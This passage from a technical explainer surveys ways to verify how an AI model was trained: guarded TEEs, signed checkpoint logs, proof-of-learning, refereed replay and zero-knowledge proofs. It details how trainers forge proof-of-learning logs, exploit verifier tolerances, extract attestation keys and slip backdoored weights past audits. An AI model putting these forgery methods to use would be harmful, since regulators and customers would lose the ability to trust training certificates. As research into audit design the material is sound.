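If a developer insists on using its own machines, the regulator could have them guarded. Inspectors would record the identity of every processor, look for interposers, seal the servers and watch the site with cameras. The training certificate would have to list the processors used, so the regulator could compare them with the inspectors' records.

The guarding would have to cover more than the run itself, because a developer could extract a processor's key before the inspectors arrive, then install the processor in the cluster and use the copied key elsewhere. On Intel servers, the inspectors could reduce this risk by supervising a factory reset, which gives the machine a new identity and invalidates endorsements of the old one. AMD's root secret is fixed in fuses, so inspectors would need to follow the chip from the factory or trust that nobody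 has extracted its secret. The regulator would also have to remove a server's processors from the list when the server leaves the site for repair or sale.

The TEE.fail attack took about 15 minutes, so even a short gap in the surveillance could give an attacker enough time. In a cluster of 1,000 servers, one compromised machine could send false gradients to the rest, as in the four-machine example. The regulator would need a rule for broken seals and camera failures. For example, the regulator could reject the certificate or ask the developer to repeat the training steps that the affected machine computed.

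A regulator would probably find this practical only for a small number of very large runs. The developer would also have to let inspectors into a building that contains its most valuable secrets, although they need to see the hardware and not the weights or data.

### Hardware designed to resist its owner

Some designs try to make the attestation key harder to steal. The exclaves described earlier keep it entirely in hardware that software can't read, which removes the kind of weakness that TEE.fail exploited in Intel's key-holding enclave. AMD's chips already keep the attestation key out of the main processor's memory, but the Milan attack used flaws in the security processor to reach the secret from which the key is derived. A separate key store therefore helps only if its firmware and circuits are sound.

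The Trustless TEE Initiative wants to avoid storing a key at all. One of its projects is a signing chip that regenerates its key when needed from tiny physical variations in the silicon. Probing the chip to read those variations tends to destroy them. The initiative also plans open chip designs and a method for inspecting a finished chip without damaging it, so that outsiders could check whether the factory built the published design.

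Open designs would let independent experts look for flaws such as the one in Milan's start-up code, and inspection would reduce the need to trust the manufacturer. Somebody would still have to record which public keys belong to inspected chips, and a verifier would have to trust that record. The signing chip alone is a four-year project, and the complete TEE still needs a feasibility study. The new hardware would also have to protect the GPUs that do the training.

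## Proofs of training that need no trusted chip

A verifier can also get evidence about a training run without relying on any chip maker. The trainer can keep a log that lets someone else repeat parts of the run. The customer can hire two companies to do the same training and compare their results. Or the trainer can produce a cryptographic proof that the training steps were correct.

### Signed logs and spot checks

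Berghoff's 2020 proposal needs only hashes and an ordinary digital signature. The trainer saves checkpoints during the run. For each one, the trainer puts the weights, the number of steps so far and the list of examples used before the next checkpoint into a Merkle tree, then signs the root. A verifier who wants certainty repeats the whole run. To save computing power, the verifier can instead pick some intervals between checkpoints at random, ask for the data used in them, and repeat only those.

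If the run has m intervals, the trainer falsified a of them and the verifier repeats v, the chance of missing the falsification is about:

Pr[missed] ≈ (1 − a/m)ᵛ

In Berghoff's example, the trainer falsifies five of the run's 2,500 intervals, and the verifier repeats 50 intervals. The trainer escapes detection about nine times out of ten.

One false interval may be enough for an attack. Berghoff points out that the trainer can lie about the number of steps, so an interval listed as 100 ordinary steps may have contained thousands of steps on poisoned data. A verifier who repeats 50 intervals misses the false one 98% of the time. The verifier could look for intervals with unusually large weight changes, but the trainer can spread the change over neighbouring checkpoints.

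### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) develops a similar idea, mainly to settle disputes over stolen models. The real owner can produce a log of the training, whereas a thief has only the final weights. The paper also proposes using the idea to check the work of outside machines in distributed training.

The trainer records the weights every k steps, the examples in each batch, hashes of those examples, and the settings. The verifier then takes these steps:

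1. Test whether the starting weights look like random numbers from the stated distribution. If the run started from an existing model, that model needs its own proof.
2. Measure how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints.
3. In each epoch, pick the Q largest moves and repeat the k steps behind each of them.
4. Accept a move if the repeated result is within a distance δ of the recorded checkpoint, to allow for rounding.

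Jia and colleagues chose the largest moves because honest updates tend to be small, so an invented jump should stand out.

Suppose a training run has 200 epochs of 390 steps, with a checkpoint every 10 steps, and the verifier checks five of the intervals between checkpoints in each epoch. The trainer stores 7,800 checkpoints, and the verifier repeats 10,000 of the 78,000 steps, or 13%. For a model with a billion weights of four bytes each, the checkpoints take up 31 terabytes.

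The trainer can keep the dataset private until the verifier asks for particular examples. With S steps per epoch and E epochs, Jia and colleagues give the expected share of the dataset that the verifier will see:

1 − (1 − Qk/S)ᴱ

In this example, the share is almost 100%. It is above 99% even if the verifier checks only one move per epoch, because each epoch exposes a different selection of examples.

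The protocol was meant to ensure that forging a log takes at least as much computation as training the model. Jia and colleagues supported this claim with analysis and experiments, but did not prove that it holds against every attack.

### Forged logs

Five months later, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, reported that they could forge a valid log with much less work than training takes. Their attacker has the stolen weights and the dataset, and invents a series of checkpoints that ends at those weights. The attacker then alters the training images until the verifier would get an acceptable result when repeating the training steps. This is easiest if neighbouring checkpoints are less than δ apart, because the altered images then only have to produce a gradient close to zero.

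The test of the starting weights doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't check their order. The attacker draws random numbers from the right distribution and puts the largest where the stolen model has its largest weight, the second largest where it has its second largest, and so on. The resulting weights pass the test as random but are already close to the stolen model's.

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), who included all seven researchers behind proof-of-learning, replied in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. They agreed that the protocol was insecure but disputed the demonstration. The forgery worked with 100 steps between checkpoints and a tolerance of 10%, but the verifier chooses these settings, and the attack failed when both were ten times smaller. They also couldn't reproduce a version of the attack that used one altered batch to jump to the stolen weights,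 and noted that Zhang and colleagues hadn't tested it.

Fang and colleagues then presented a forgery that takes less computation and works against any fixed tolerance. In the one-weight model, suppose a thief has the final weight of 3.0028 and the verifier accepts differences of up to 0.01. The thief lists 201 equal moves from 1 to 3.0028, each just under 0.01, and records a learning rate of almost zero. When the verifier repeats a move, the weight hardly changes, so the result is within 0.01 of the next recorded weight. The log passes even if the verifier repeats every move, and the thief never computes a gradient. A customer who had fixed the learning rate in advance would notice, but proof-of-learning takes the settings from the trainer's log.

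Their other forgery exploits the verifier's choice to check the largest updates. In each epoch, the attacker makes five genuine updates with a high learning rate and fabricates smaller ones for the rest. A verifier who checks the five largest therefore sees only genuine training.

Fang and colleagues suggested a partial repair that caps the tolerance at the size of the recorded move or the repeated one, whichever is smaller. In the one-weight forgery, the repeated move is almost zero, so the tolerance is too, and the verifier rejects the log. This rule stopped all the attacks known at the time, but Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can prove such a protocol secure without a better theory of how deep learning converges.

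Proof-of-learning is also poorly suited to detecting backdoors. If a trainer plants one through many ordinary-sized updates on mislabelled images, the verifier has no reason to pick those updates to check.

### Refereed replay

Instead of relying on spot checks, a customer can pay two companies to train the same model. If the hashes of the two final models match, the customer accepts the result. If they differ, a referee repeats a tiny part of the run to find out which company is wrong. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method from a 2013 protocol for ordinary programs.

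Suppose the run has 1,024 steps, company A is honest and company B forged step 700. They agree on the starting weights but not on the final ones. In each round, the referee asks both for the hash of the checkpoint halfway between the last one they agree on and the earliest one known to differ:

| Round | Checkpoint compared | Hashes | The dispute starts between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | Match | 512 and 1,024 |
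| 2 | 768 | Differ | 512 and 768 |
| 3 | 640 | Match | 640 and 768 |
| 4 | 704 | Differ | 640 and 704 |
| 5 | 672 | Match | 672 and 704 |
| 6 | 688 | Match | 688 and 704 |
| 7 | 696 | Match | 696 and 704 |
| 8 | 700 | Differ | 696 and 700 |
| 9 | 698 | Match | 698 and 700 |
| 10 | 699 | Match | 699 and 700 |

The companies agree on the weights after step 699 and disagree after step 700, so the referee has to repeat only step 700. A run of a million steps would take 20 rounds.

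This search may need the hash after any step, and hashing each checkpoint takes about 15 seconds for a model with 8 billion weights. Verde therefore saves fewer checkpoints and compares many hashes at once. In the example, the companies could save one checkpoint every 32 steps. The first comparison would place the dispute between steps 672 and 704. Both companies would then repeat those 32 steps, about 3% of the run, and a second comparison would identify step 700.

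Even one training step of a large model may be too much for the referee to recompute. The companies therefore list the operations within the step, such as matrix products, with hashes of their inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operation on which they disagree and recomputes only that, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. Each checkpoint's hash is the Merkle root of this list, so company B can't substitute a different list once the dispute has begun.

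The customer gets the correct model as long as at least one company is honest and the referee is reliable. If both companies cheat in different ways, the referee exposes one and accepts the other's false model. If they collude and return the same false model, the referee has no dispute to settle and the cheating goes undetected.

The companies and the referee must also round numbers identically, because a harmless difference would look like cheating. Arun and colleagues found that their reproducible software made runs of a language model with a billion weights take about 60% longer, so two runs would take about 3.2 times as much computing time as one ordinary run. The slowdown may be greater on larger systems. Gensyn measured a slowdown of 5 to 7 times with Open-1B's software, at which two runs would take 10 to 14 times as much computing time.

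Both companies need the training data, and the referee needs access to it. This is acceptable for public data. To check a large developer, a regulator would have to find a second organization with a similar cluster, and the developer would have to give that organization the data and the training program.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For training, the statement could be that running a published program on committed data and starting weights produces the committed final weights. If the statement is false, the trainer has only a negligible chance of making a proof that passes. The proof reveals nothing further about the data or weights, but *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the training method isn't secret, because the verification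 procedure encodes it.

The trainer makes the proof by writing the computation as equations over a finite field, the kind of number system used in Freivalds' check, and committing to the values in them. Many of these equations are sums of products from matrix multiplications. The sumcheck method lets the verifier check a long sum without adding up its terms.

Suppose the trainer has committed to the numbers 2, 3, 5 and 7 and claims that they add up to 17. The formula g(a, b) = 2 + 3a + b + ab produces these four numbers when a and b are each 0 or 1. The check goes as follows:

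1. The trainer adds g(a, 0) and g(a, 1) and sends the result, 5 + 7a. This equals 5 for a = 0 and 12 for a = 1, and the verifier confirms that 5 + 12 = 17.
2. The verifier picks a random value for a, say 4, which turns 5 + 7a into 33.
3. The trainer sends g(4, b) = 14 + 5b. The verifier confirms that its values for b = 0 and b = 1, 14 and 19, add up to 33.
4. The verifier picks a random b, say 3, and gets 29. The trainer then has to prove from the commitment that g(4, 3) is 29.

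A trainer who claims a total of 18 has to send a false formula in the first step, such as 5 + 8a. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false formula almost certainly gives a wrong value at the random a. The trainer then has to send another false formula, and the final check against the commitment fails. With n variables, the method checks a sum of 2ⁿ numbers in n rounds, so a million terms take 20 rounds. Real systems work modulo a large prime, which makes it extremely unlikely that the random a lands where the two lines cross.

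For nonlinear functions, the trainer proves that each input-output pair it used appears in a fixed table of correct pairs. All the arithmetic is exact, so an attacker has no numerical tolerance to exploit. But the proof covers training in whole-number or fixed-point arithmetic, not the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs normally use.

### The largest training steps proved

The largest recent proofs cover single steps of fine-tuning. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that *VeriLoRA* (2025) took 122 to 249 seconds to prove each step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. When they ran its software on a 13-billion-weight model with inputs of 2,048 word fragments, one proof took 327 seconds and needed 45 gigabytes of GPU memory, too much for a 40-gigabyte card.

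VeriLoRA proves that LoRA fine-tuning, which updates only a small set of added weights, was done correctly. At 249 seconds per step, proving 10,000 steps would take one GPU 29 days, although several GPUs could prove different steps in parallel.

Checking these proofs is also slow. In Xia and colleagues' tests, checking a proof took 14 to 31% as long as making it. For the proof that took 327 seconds to make, checking would take at least 45 seconds, while the training step itself takes a fraction of a second. A verifier who was allowed to see the data and had a suitable GPU could check the step much faster by repeating it.

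*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step. It combines the proofs of all steps into a single 4.1-megabyte proof, which a laptop can check in about 0.18 seconds. Xia and colleagues list its model size as not reported, so its speed is hard to compare with VeriLoRA's.

Some systems called proofs of training prove how well a finished model performs, not how it was trained. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the trainer commits to a finished model before an auditor chooses test texts, then proves how well the model does on them. For a 13-billion-weight model, proving the tested operations took 131 seconds, and that time doesn't depend on how long the original training took. A backdoored model can pass this audit just as it can pass ordinary tests.

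### Is the overhead really a thousandfold?

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* states that the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs can exceed 1,000 times even for models with 0.01 billion (10 million) weights. Results from individual systems broadly support this:

- VeriDP, a system for private training, takes up to 8.5 seconds per example on one processor core and handles models of up to 11.2 million weights. A fully connected network of that size needs about 67 million operations per example. At 10 billion operations per second, that takes 6.7 milliseconds, so the overhead would be about 1,300 times.
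- Kaizen took about 15 minutes per training iteration for the image classifier VGG-11, according to Liang and colleagues. Even if an ordinary iteration took half a second, the overhead would be 1,800 times.
- zkDL proves an update of a 10-million-weight network on 64 examples in under a second. If a GPU normally needs a millisecond for that update, the overhead is below 1,000 times.

The factor depends on the proof system and the hardware used for comparison. Arun and colleagues give a higher figure of at least 10,000 times.

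Proving a full pretraining run would be impractical even if the proof took only 1,000 times as long as the training. Open-1B trained for about four weeks on 48 GPUs, so a proof would take the same GPUs about 77 years. The real factor would probably be higher, because pretraining updates every weight. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* estimates that updating only a small set of added weights makes the proof about ten times smaller.

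### Comparison with trusted execution environments

| Method | Who has to be trusted | Overhead | Who sees the data | Largest scale shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | The verifier, and nobody may find a cheaper forgery | Checkpoint storage, plus 13% of the steps repeated in the example above | The trainer and verifier | Image classifiers such as ResNet-50 |
| Refereed replay | The referee and at least one of the companies | At least 2 times the computing, about 3.2 times with reproducible software | All the companies and the referee | Speed tests with 1 billion weights |
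| Zero-knowledge proof | Nobody, if the cryptography and software are sound | About 1,000 times or more | Only the trainer | Single fine-tuning steps with 13 billion weights |
| CPU-based TEE that repeats some GPU steps | The processor's maker and whoever guards the machine | 4 to 15% on language tasks | The trainer | Fine-tuning of GPT-2 |
| TEE that includes the GPUs | The makers of both chips and whoever guards the machines | 11 to 24% | Only the attested program, if the data arrive encrypted | Speed tests with about 43 billion weights |

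A customer with public data and a small model can realistically use refereed replay instead of a TEE. A developer with secret data who wants to convince a regulator can choose between a TEE, which requires the regulator to trust the hardware, and a zero-knowledge proof, which is practical only for small jobs.

Like attestation, none of these methods detects poisoned data or a backdoor in the agreed training code. In refereed replay, two honest companies would run the code and return the same backdoored model, so the referee would have no disagreement to resolve. With proof-of-learning, the trainer can even choose a harmful batch order, because the verifier repeats the logged batches without checking who chose their order.

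### Using replay to check a TEE

In GINN and *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, a TEE repeats some of the GPU's steps, but nobody checks the TEE. An outside auditor could check it if the attested program published a hash of each checkpoint during the run. The auditor would later repeat randomly chosen intervals on separate hardware, which could expose a certificate forged with a stolen attestation key.

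The forger could still train honestly until the last interval and then switch to a backdoored model. An auditor that repeats 2% of the intervals would miss this 98% of the time. But if the auditor receives all the checkpoints, it can measure how far the weights moved in every interval without repeating any training. If the approved program clips its updates, honest training can move the weights only so far in one interval, and a larger jump reveals the forgery. The forger then has to spread the change over many false intervals, which makes random checks effective, as in GINN.

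To check the developer's TEE by replay, the auditor would need the data for the training intervals it repeats. To keep that data secret, the auditor could use its own TEE, whose attestation the developer would verify before sending anything. The developer would then depend on the auditor's TEE for secrecy.

Alternatively, the developer could supply zero-knowledge proofs for the sampled steps, so the auditor would never see the data. Each proof for the 13-billion-weight model takes 327 seconds, so 100 proofs would take one GPU about nine hours. The developer would have to run the original training in the fixed-point arithmetic that the proofs use.
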